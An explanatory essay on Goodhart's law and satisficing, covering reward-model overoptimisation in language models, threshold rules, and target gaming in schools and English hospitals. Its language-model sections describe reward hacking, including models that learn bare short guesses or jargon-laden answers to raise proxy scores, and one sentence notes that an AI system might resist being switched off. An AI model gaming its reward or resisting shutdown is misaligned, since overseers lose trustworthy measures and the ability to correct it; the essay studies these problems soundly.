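Suppose there are two goods, food and fuel, each with a true weight of ½. If the agent estimates the weight of food at 0.25, the loss is 0.14, and the household is as well off as if it had spent 87% of its budget optimally. That share falls to 20% at an estimate of 0.01 and to 2% at 0.0001. The loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, which is the weight this model gives an unmentioned feature. This happens because the logarithm makes a household with none of a good infinitely badly off, an assumption that is more reasonable for food than for cinema tickets.

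These losses compare the agent with a perfect shopper, so they don't show whether the agent should have optimised its faulty estimate less. In a simulation of the model, an agent ranks 1,000 random budgets by estimated utility, and results are averaged over many sets of true and estimated weights. The logarithm of each estimate's error factor follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and average true utility rises all the way up the ranking, from about −50 for the budget ranked 200th from the bottom to about −37 for the top one. On average, the agent does best by maximising, even though its top-ranked budget is often not the best one in a particular case.

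With σ = 3, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of 20. True utility rises until about the 950th budget, then falls sharply over the top 50. An agent that always took the budget at the 95th percentile would do better than one that took the budget it ranked highest. One likely reason is that such large errors make one good seem far more valuable than the others, so the top budgets spend almost everything on it. The effect is stronger when there are fewer goods and when their true weights are similar.

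Instead of stopping short, an agent that knew how its errors arise could calculate the expected true utility of each budget and maximise that, much as the head of department can halve each applicant's score. On average, this would avoid the decline. But the agent would need the right value of σ. If it wrongly assumed σ = 1, it might end up in the top 50.

### Over-optimisation in language models

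Researchers can measure the effect in language models, because developers train many of them against a learned proxy. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Measuring true quality throughout training would require a great many human judgements.

To avoid the expense of human labelling, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

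They applied pressure in two ways. One was to take the best of n answers, and the other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. In the first, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it predicted the gold scores well.

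The Gaussian model can't produce such a fall, because in it a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but not at ten times the length. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

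Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its base than best-of-n selection did to reach similar results, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods. A large change to the model can leave the reward unaffected, and a small, well-aimed change can affect it a lot. They also found that a penalty on divergence worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence.

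Later work found the same curve with other proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a rubric, a list of criteria for marking each answer, as its proxy. In its medical experiment, the true score on a different set of health questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

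Judges that reason before they give a verdict don't remove the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model was trained against such a judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are not comparable, and the paper does not claim that people would have seen a decline.

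The proxy may also fail almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and the model's accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. This is a small study of one training run, but it uses accuracy as the true measure, so the decline does not depend on which of two judges is right.

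New feedback should help, since a reward model can learn from the new answers that optimisation produces. The formula from Gao and colleagues predicts that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that a language model and its evaluator also adapt to each other, and often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

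### Where to stop

When true value rises and then falls, stopping at the peak avoids the loss. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to work out when to stop without seeing the true reward. They first checked how common the fall is in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. For each world they drew a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies, and then increased the optimisation pressure. True reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so about four in five had no such peak. That share depends on how they sampled worlds and rewards.

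They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. This makes each policy a point in a many-sided solid, and a reward is a direction in that space. The optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, and then has to slide along the face. Each new face can turn its path further from the proxy's direction, but the proxy still rises as long as the angle between the two is less than 90°.

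The stopping rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose this limit is 30°. A step within 60° of the proxy's direction must then be within 90° of the true direction, so it can't lower the true reward. A step at 70° might lower it, so the rule stops there. With a correct limit, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, because it stops when a decline becomes possible, which is often well before one begins.

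Setting the limit on the angle requires knowing something about the true objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point for a general-purpose AI system in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The first claim is persuasive, since the turning point depends on errors that the developers haven't identified. They also suggest that, under strong optimisation, a proxy plausibly works against its purpose by default. The results on tails support this only for some kinds of error, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not clearly show the heavy tails that their theorem requires.

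The amount of data behind a proxy offers a more modest guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence of K nats, using M comparisons, can improve on the base by at most about

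σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Up to log(pM) nats, more pressure can bring more reward. Beyond that point the comparisons contain no information that could justify further selection.

The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely. The peak true reward grew with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but log M fitted the smallest reward models about as well, so the exact curve remains uncertain. Gao and colleagues had previously found no clean rule for the effect of data.

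Nobody knows p for a real system, so the formula can't give a safe number of nats, but it does show how the limit should change with the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons support about 4.6 more nats, roughly what it takes to choose among a hundred times as many answers. The theory explains why the gains run out, but it doesn't predict that results will then get worse if a poor proxy continues to guide the choice. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with a model trained against the proxy.

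## What replacing a maximum with several thresholds changes

Simon's rule for several metrics divides the feasible set S into states that pass and states that fail. If M₁ to Mₘ are the metrics and kᵢ is the threshold for metric i, the acceptable states are

A = {s in S : Mᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for every i}.

The rule leaves open which state in A the satisficer takes, a gap that quantilisers and similar selection rules try to fill.

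Maximising is a limiting case of this rule. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) study an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards vary around unknown averages. They measure an option's shortfall as max{k − m, 0}, where m is its average reward and k is the threshold, so every satisfactory option has a shortfall of zero. If k lies between the averages of the best and second-best options, only the best one passes, so the satisficer has to find the same option as a maximiser.

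Reverdy and colleagues also distinguish a threshold on the average reward from a threshold on each reward as it arrives. Suppose a department's yearly number of papers is normally distributed with a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 5. The department meets a threshold of 40 on average but misses it in about one year in three. To reach 40 in nine years out of ten, it needs a mean of 46.4. A department head who wants to meet the threshold reliably each year therefore has to aim well above it.

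### One threshold or two

In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are constrained by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. Maximising happiness alone gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is about 4.25.

Suppose the agent instead accepts any state with x ≥ 3. The best feasible state, worth 6.64, passes, but so does (3, 0), which is worth only 3, less than the maximiser achieves. If the agent draws at random from the acceptable states, with equal areas equally likely, true utility averages about 5.0. That is better than maximising happiness, but nearly a quarter of the draws are worse. The threshold removes the pressure to sacrifice beauty but still allows the agent to do so.

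With the threshold y ≥ 3 added, every acceptable state is worth at least 6, and a random one is worth about 6.4. In general, if true utility rises with every feature and the metrics measure features exactly, the guaranteed minimum is the utility of a state with each measured feature at its threshold and each unmeasured feature at its lower bound. Further thresholds raise this minimum only if they cover features that had none.

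### Passing every metric or adding them up

Thresholds lose much of their effect if an agent earns a point for each one it meets and then maximises the total. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models with one reward for a correct answer and another for a desirable property such as brevity. In one experiment, a model earned the second reward if its answer was below a threshold of 200 tokens (word fragments). A model trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to give a bare guess, which was short and usually wrong.

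The paper explains this with a choice between guessing and working through the problem, where a right answer earns one point and a short answer earns one point. In one set of the paper's figures, guessing always produces a short answer and is right 10% of the time. Working through the problem is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, and its short answers are always right. Guessing therefore earns an average of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 points, and working earns 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01. Training on the sum favours guessing, although both rewards measure something useful.

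If a rule gives a reward only when both thresholds are met, guessing and working both average 0.1. Guessing no longer has an advantage, but neither does working, because a long correct answer gets the same reward as a wrong one. Li and colleagues propose rewarding correctness and adding the reward for brevity only if the answer is correct. If each reward is worth one point, guessing then averages 0.2 and working averages 1.01.

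The tests covered several models. With the brevity reward, the language model Qwen3-4B scored 0.581 when trained this way and 0.220 when trained on the sum, on a measure that allows four attempts at each problem. Training this way also made its answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did. Lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Slack and the unmeasured feature

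Both features in Neth's example have a metric once the second threshold is in place. We can see what happens to an unmeasured feature by adding a third one, z. The budget is now 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 30, true utility is x + y + z, and each feature again has a lower bound of zero. In a department, x might stand for papers, y for teaching and z for the help colleagues give one another.

An agent that maximises x + y sets z to zero, which still uses one unit of the budget, and divides the other 29 equally between x and y. Each reaches about 3.86, and the total is 7.72. Thresholds of 3 and 3 use only 16 units. If the agent stops there, 14 units are left for z, enough to raise it to log₂ 14, or about 3.81. The total would then be 9.81, close to the best possible total of 9.97.

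Slack is what remains of the budget once every threshold is met. The table shows how it shrinks as the thresholds rise.

| Threshold for both x and y | Budget left | Highest possible z | Total if z gets all the slack | Total if z gets none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 4.46 | 8.46 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 3.81 | 9.81 | 6.00 |
| 3.5 | 7.4 | 2.88 | 9.88 | 7.00 |
| 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.10 | 8.70 | 7.60 |
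| 4 | None | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible |

The last column is for an agent that leaves x and y at their thresholds and wastes the slack. With thresholds of 3, the result is worth 6, which is worse than the maximiser's 7.72. An agent that uses the slack on x and y ends up in the maximiser's state, which also meets both thresholds. If the agent instead picks at random from all acceptable states, z averages about 1.4 and the total about 8.3.

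Thresholds create slack but do not direct it to what nobody measures. The result depends on how people use that slack when no metric guides them. If staff already want to help one another and lack only the time, thresholds may work well.

Neth raises this limit when discussing agents that try to do well on a set of proxies. Such a set can still omit something important if nobody can measure it. A third threshold would solve the problem in the example only if somebody found a way to measure z.

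### How much selection several thresholds apply

A satisficer can also exert strong selection pressure. Suppose a fraction p of the base distribution passes the thresholds, and the satisficer draws from the passing options in proportion to their original probabilities. Each passing option becomes 1/p times as likely, and the others become impossible. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of this factor, is therefore log(1/p).

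If the metrics are independent, the fractions that pass each one multiply, so the pressures add up.

| Rule | Share that passes | Selection pressure (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One metric above its median | 1 in 2 | 0.69 |
| One metric in its top tenth | 1 in 10 | 2.30 |
| Ten metrics, none in its worst 5% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Ten metrics, each above its median | 1 in 1,024 | 6.93 |
| Ten metrics, each in its top tenth | 1 in 10 billion | 23.03 |

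Choosing the best of 100 options on one metric applies 3.62 nats of pressure. Requiring a department to be above the median on ten independent metrics applies 6.93 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 2,800 options. But ten thresholds that exclude only very poor results apply less pressure than a single threshold at the median. Whether a system of thresholds is moderate depends on both their number and their level.

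How hard it is to pass several thresholds also depends on how the metrics are related. If ten metrics always rise and fall together, passing all of them is no harder than passing one. If they compete for resources, passing all of them is harder than it would be if they were independent. In the happiness example, about 22% of the feasible area has x ≥ 3, and the same share has y ≥ 3. If x and y were independent, the pressure from both thresholds would be 3.1 nats. Only 1.3% of the area passes both, so the actual pressure is 4.4 nats, more than choosing the best of 100.

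Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit, so the comparison with the best of 100 needs a small qualification. With only two equally likely outcomes, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the chooser makes. The formula is nearly exact when the same outcome is rarely drawn twice. For 100 draws, if no outcome has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats.

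The total may not predict harm, which would be a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues said in an online discussion of their work on reward models that they had used this divergence mostly because earlier researchers did. When ten independent metrics must each exceed their medians, each receives only 0.69 nats of pressure, so the satisficer has no special reason to seek out extreme errors in any of them. But passing all ten thresholds at once is unusual. People may have learned what the metrics mean from departments that pass five or six, and a department that passes all ten may do so in some unfamiliar way.

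Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that several metrics behave similarly to one. This is a reasonable warning that thresholds still exert selection pressure, but the total pressure can be much greater than the pressure on each metric.

### What satisficing gives up

If the measure has only the harmless kind of error in the earlier hiring example, stopping early lowers the expected quality of the choice. An applicant drawn at random from the top tenth has an average score of 2.48. On average, half of that score reflects real quality, so the applicant's expected quality is 1.24, compared with 1.77 for the highest scorer among 100.

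Part of this difference arises because the threshold selects less strongly, and part because it selects less efficiently. Choosing the best of 26 applicants applies about the same selection pressure as the threshold, 2.30 nats, but gives a higher expected quality of 1.40. The threshold does worse because it treats everyone in the top tenth alike, which discards useful information about their order.

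The threshold does, however, work well for Simon's purpose of saving effort. A head who interviews applicants one at a time and hires the first from the top tenth needs ten interviews on average. Interviewing ten applicants and hiring the best gives a lower expected quality, 1.09.

Satisficing is a useful defence against Goodhart's law only where the proxy breaks down at high values or leaves something out. The heavy-tailed errors in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model are an example of the first problem, and the third feature z is an example of the second. If neither problem is present, a head who stops at a satisfactory applicant hires a worse researcher on average.

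### Setting the levels

A designer who can sometimes observe the true objective can look for the point where a higher proxy score stops helping. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this the proxy point. They trained a language model to continue everyday conversations, using two proxies. One compared the wording of each reply with that of a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they maximised either proxy alone, an evaluation score rose and then fell. They proposed using these proxy points as thresholds.

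Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best pair of thresholds differed from the pair they got by testing each proxy separately, so a designer cannot safely set each threshold in isolation. A minimum may also fail to stop a metric from rising past its proxy point while the agent works on the others, so they also considered maximum levels and exact targets. A department, for example, might set a maximum number of papers as well as a minimum.

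The method also requires a reliable evaluation score. In this experiment, the score was an average of other automatic measures of text quality, used in place of human ratings, and those measures could have flaws of their own. The experiment covered only one small task with two proxies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a more cautious variant, which estimates the proxy point several times and uses the most conservative estimate.

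A designer without access to the true objective can set thresholds from the base distribution. If a threshold is set at the level that half of ordinary departments reach, the pressure from that metric is limited to 0.69 nats. This keeps the agent among fairly ordinary plans, though it doesn't show that the level is good enough. The designer has to keep the original distribution as the reference, because a median recalculated each year would rise as departments tried to pass it.

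Current levels can also guide the choice of thresholds. If teaching is adequate now, its current level is a natural minimum. In the happiness example, thresholds at the starting state (3, 3) guarantee that true utility never falls below its starting value of 6. The method would work poorly in a world that starts at (2, 2), where it guarantees only 4. Any threshold also gives people a reason to manipulate results near the cut-off, which can make a sensible level less useful once it is public.

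### When no option passes

Thresholds that are easy to meet separately may be impossible to meet together. With the budget of 20, happiness and beauty can each reach 4.25, but they can't both reach 3.5, because that would use 22.6 units. Reverdy and colleagues avoid the single-metric version of this problem by assuming that at least one option reaches the threshold, but a designer who doesn't know the feasible set can't make that assumption.

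When no option met the aspiration level, Simon proposed searching more widely and then lowering the level. With several metrics, someone must also decide which level to lower. Suppose the thresholds are 4 for happiness and 4 for beauty. Keeping happiness at 4 leaves room for only 2 units of beauty, and keeping beauty at 4 leaves room for only 2 units of happiness. Both states are worth 6. Lowering the two levels equally leads to about 3.32 of each, worth 6.64. To choose between these options, the agent must decide how much one feature is worth in terms of the other, a decision it had postponed by using thresholds.

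The agent could instead accept the state with the smallest total shortfall. In this example, that also leads to 3.32 of each. But if the agent counts a shortfall in happiness three times as heavily as one in beauty, it ends at about 3.91 of happiness and 2.32 of beauty, the same state that a maximiser with those weights would choose.

The danger is clearest when one feature, z, is unmeasured. With the budget of 30 and thresholds of 4 for x and y, the agent that minimises the total shortfall ends with x and y at 3.86 and z at zero, exactly as the maximiser does. Lowering both thresholds only until some option passes gives the same result, because thresholds of 3.86 leave no slack. Thresholds set slightly too high can therefore remove all the protection, and restoring it requires lowering them well below the highest feasible level.

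### Changing the proxy or stopping when things worsen

Neth considers three other responses to proxy failure and finds problems with each. One is to require only that an agent's preferences be consistent, since a consistent agent acts as if it maximised some utility function. This provides no protection, because an agent with terrible aims can also be consistent.

A more promising response is to change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can lead to the best feasible state if the proxy always covers the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity and the agent holds all other features constant. A feature's sensitivity is the extra utility it provides per unit of budget.

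The three-feature example shows how well this can work:

1. Start at (3, 3, 0), where z has the highest sensitivity. Hold y at 3 and maximise x + z. Both reach 3.46, and the total rises from 6 to 9.92.
2. Now y has the highest sensitivity. Hold z at 3.46 and maximise x + y. Both reach 3.25, and the total rises to 9.96, just short of the maximum of 9.97.

Neth objects that the first step requires measuring z, when the proxy was used because no such measurement was available. Choosing the right features also requires knowing how true utility responds to each of them. The agent must hold the remaining features constant, although it may be unable to observe them. The proof also assumes Compactness, which Neth considers too strong. He still accepts the broader lesson that replacing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure.

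His third response, "chill optimization", is for people to maximise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This needs less information, because they only have to know whether things are getting better or worse. In the two-feature example, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and spends its spare budget on happiness reaches a true utility of 6.58. Trading beauty for more happiness then lowers true utility, so an observer who notices at once can stop close to the maximum of 6.64.

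The main difficulty is noticing the decline in time. If the observer sees it only after the agent has given up one unit of beauty, true utility has already fallen back to 6, erasing the entire gain. Neth adds that a decline may have other causes, such as a natural disaster or an opponent's actions, and that stopping a helpful process would then be a mistake. Public bodies may also have legal or institutional reasons to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

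Improvement in the proxy can't replace this evidence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may begin to fall before the proxy stops improving, and therefore recommends a protected source of evidence about quality, separate from the judge that guides the optimisation. The timing is harder still with several proxies, because each may fail at a different point, as Moskovitz and colleagues note.

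Thresholds deal with that last problem by setting a separate stopping point for each metric in advance. Unlike waiting for a decline, this can work even if the harm would take years to appear. But a level set in advance may be wrong, and a satisficer that has met all its thresholds will not notice if z is falling. A department could therefore use both methods, stopping at 40 papers and asking staff from time to time whether the department is getting worse.

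## How people respond to thresholds in schools and hospitals

Simon's house seller sets the threshold that offers must reach. In schools and hospitals, a government usually sets the threshold, and staff gain or lose depending on whether they reach it. The government may be content with any result above the threshold, but staff have a reason to maximise their chance of reaching it, so they are not satisficers. This explains much of what researchers have found when public services adopt thresholds.

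### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, an American federal law introduced in 2002, judged schools by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. Chicago had introduced similar rules in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that after each reform, Chicago pupils in the middle of the achievement range made notable gains in reading and mathematics, but the weakest pupils did not.

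The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, so Neal and Schanzenbach could study what happens when a standard changes. Their results suggest that teachers shift attention towards pupils near the current standard.

A calculation shows why a school might do this. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a pupil's score on the day varies around the expected score with a standard deviation of 5. Extra lessons raise any pupil's expected score by 5 points.

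| Expected score | Chance of passing without extra lessons | Chance with extra lessons | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 2% | 16% | 14 |
| 55 | 16% | 50% | 34 |
| 60 | 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 65 | 84% | 98% | 14 |
| 75 | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1 |

The pupil at 40 would learn as much from the lessons as the pupil at 55, but giving them to the pupil at 55 raises the school's pass rate about 260 times as much. A school that wants the highest pass rate and can't afford lessons for everyone will choose pupils just below the pass mark or right on it. If the pass mark were 45, the pupil at 40 would be among those whose lessons raised the pass rate most. Which pupils get help therefore depends on where the pass mark is set, even if nobody intended that.

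The Chicago reforms raised the scores of many pupils in the middle, though some of that gain may reflect practice for the test. The name "No Child Left Behind" implied that the weakest pupils would benefit too, but judging schools by the number of passes gave them little reason to help pupils who were very unlikely to pass.

### Star ratings in the English health service

In 2001, the English Department of Health began publishing yearly star ratings for trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in the National Health Service (NHS). Each rating summarised about 50 targets, including a few key ones. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, assessed the system using evidence up to 2004.

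Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, but in April to June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they offer a rough comparison. At the end of March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited more than a year for a planned admission. Almost nobody in England had, according to the official figures.

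The ambulance figures help separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of rewarding people for reaching it. From 1996, ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. The target became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. The threshold was the same throughout, but managers now had much more to lose by missing it.

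Some of the reported improvement was not real. If ambulance crews record times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. In some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly implies that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

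Hospitals found other ways to meet the A&E targets. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other people. A separate target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of the decision to admit them, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In 2004–05, 96% of patients officially spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had.

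The worst documented harm came from disruption to follow-up appointments, which no target covered. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. In the earlier example with three features, modest thresholds left enough slack for the unmeasured one. A clinic that can see new patients on time only by taking appointments from existing patients has no slack, so meeting the threshold does the same damage as maximising the metric.

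Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data and the trusts being assessed supplied much of it. The studies they collected found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations. They acknowledge that some people do not game targets. In 2000, for example, St George's, a London trust, twice reported failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and then voluntarily suspended it. Bevan and Hood worry that such people learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage when their neighbours manipulate the figures.

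### A four-hour limit that saved lives

Later evidence on A&E departments is much more favourable to thresholds. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for each patient who stayed over four hours, more than twice the average payment it received per patient.

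The policy covered the whole of England, and no systematic data on waiting times existed from before it began. Gruber and colleagues therefore had to estimate what would have happened without the target from the shape of the data:

1. They counted visits by length, in steps of ten minutes, and found a large spike just before four hours.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to visits of less than 180 minutes or more than 400, which they assumed the target did not affect.
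3. They used the curve to fill in the range between, as an estimate of how long those visits would have been without the target. They chose the 400-minute limit so that the surplus of visits before four hours matched the shortage after it.

By this estimate, the target shortened affected visits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, and shortened those that would otherwise have lasted more than four hours by 59 minutes.

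Measuring the effect on deaths was harder, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If the target moves some of them into the group that leaves between three and four hours, the death rate in that group will rise even if nobody's care gets worse. Suppose 80% of the group would have left then anyway, with an expected death rate of 2%, and the other 20% would have stayed longer, with an expected rate of 3%. The group's expected rate is then 2.2%. If its actual rate is 1.9%, the target has lowered deaths by about 14%, but comparing it with the original 2% would show a fall of only 5%.

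Gruber and colleagues used a calculation of this kind and found that deaths within 30 days of the visit were 14% lower among the patients affected. The reduction was still 3% after a year. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same figures of 21 minutes and 14%.

The threshold also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, but the extra patients used few resources on the ward, which suggests that doctors admitted them mainly to end their measured waiting time. Government payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5%. Gruber and colleagues still consider the reduction in deaths cost-effective.

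The researchers attribute the reduction in deaths to shorter waits rather than extra admissions. Deaths fell more at the levels of severity where the target shortened waits more. The target's effect on admissions depended on how crowded the wards were, but its effect on deaths did not. Most of the reduction was also in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment. A VoxEU column about the study describes these comparisons between groups as strong evidence, but not proof, that shorter waits caused the improvement.

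The main estimate depends on the assumptions that the target did not change the care of patients who would have left within three hours, and that the patients whom hospitals hurried through were typical of those who would have stayed beyond four hours. Checks on patients' age and other characteristics were consistent with the second assumption. The study compares hospitals with and without the incentive while holding staffing and computer systems fixed, so it doesn't measure everything the policy changed. It also leaves out anyone who died waiting for an ambulance.

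Even so, this is good evidence that a threshold with strong penalties can help people. Waiting time was a useful proxy here because delay itself seems to harm some patients. Hospitals did sacrifice other things to reduce waits, but the benefit appears to have outweighed the losses.

### Bunching at the threshold

Both the ambulance times and the A&E times bunch just inside the limit, but for different reasons. The ambulance spike came at least partly from altered records. In A&E, Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if nobody tampers with them, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, although a little more tampering would have saved them from a fine. A spike therefore shows that people respond to the threshold,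 but researchers need further evidence to tell whether they changed the work or only the figures.

If bunching is real, staff shift effort towards whoever is about to cross the threshold. When a department had many patients close to the four-hour limit, new arrivals likely to need three to four hours waited longer than the length of the queue would explain, but those likely to leave sooner did not. The doctors seem to have taken time from patients whose deadlines were still far off.

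Once a patient has waited more than four hours, any further wait has no effect on whether the hospital meets a four-hour target. Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* describes how Homerton, a hospital in east London, could meet its four-hour target while 972 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed. The article attributes the long waits more to a shortage of beds than to the target, since one in six beds held a patient who was medically ready to leave. But the four-hour target alone gave the hospital no reason to prefer a wait of five hours to one of thirteen. A second threshold at 12 hours gives it a reason, at least until the patient has waited that long.

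### Slippage above the threshold

People who gain nothing by exceeding a threshold may let better performance decline towards it. Bevan and Hood found signs of this among ambulance trusts, which seemed to aim for 75% and no more. Some trusts allegedly reached that figure by moving depots from the countryside to towns. People in rural areas would then have waited longer, even though the trust met its target overall.

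In A&E, by contrast, managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible through within four hours each day, even if they had already reached the required percentage. Fear of missing the target later, concern for patients, or both may have kept hospitals from relaxing.

A more recent scheme rewarded performance over a much shorter period. In March 2025, the NHS in England offered £150 million for buildings and equipment to trusts with the best or most improved A&E waiting times. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Capital Incentive Scheme Analysis 2024/25* (2025) reports steep declines in ranking and performance in the following months, once trusts had secured the money. One explanation is that trusts let their performance slip. Another is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because trusts with the best results in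 a single month owe them partly to luck, and their later results tend to be worse. Because the money went to the best and most improved trusts, the scheme was closer to a contest than to a plain threshold.

For March 2026, trusts could instead share £80 million if they got 90% of patients through major A&E departments within four hours and met a condition on 12-hour waits. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine welcomed slight reductions in waiting but said the scheme had missed the mark (*Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'*, 2026). The college represents the doctors who work in these departments, so it is well informed but not neutral.

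If an ambulance trust slips from 85% to the 75% threshold and spends the savings on better care for other patients, the threshold has worked as intended. The decline does harm if 75% was never good enough, or if the savings go towards passing some other test.

### The ratchet

Soviet planners tended to base each year's production targets on the previous year's output, so a factory director who greatly exceeded one target would face a much harder one the next year. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who wrote in 1958 that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

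Suppose a department could comfortably publish 50 papers a year but needs only 40 for its bonus, and the university sets each year's threshold at the previous year's total. If the department publishes 50, it receives the same bonus as it would for 40 and must publish 50 the next year. A head who foresees this and expects to stay in the job will publish 40 and hold back the other ten. If the head doesn't foresee it, the department will publish all 50 and then face increasing pressure, as with Simon's rising aspiration level. So the ratchet either increases the pressure on the metric or leads people to hide what they can do.

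Attempts to prevent slippage can conflict with attempts to prevent the ratchet. A single national threshold does not rise with any one trust's success, but it gives trusts already above it no reason to keep their performance that high. Setting each trust's threshold from its own past results keeps pressure on the best trusts but punishes them for improving. Bevan and Hood mention earlier research that found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

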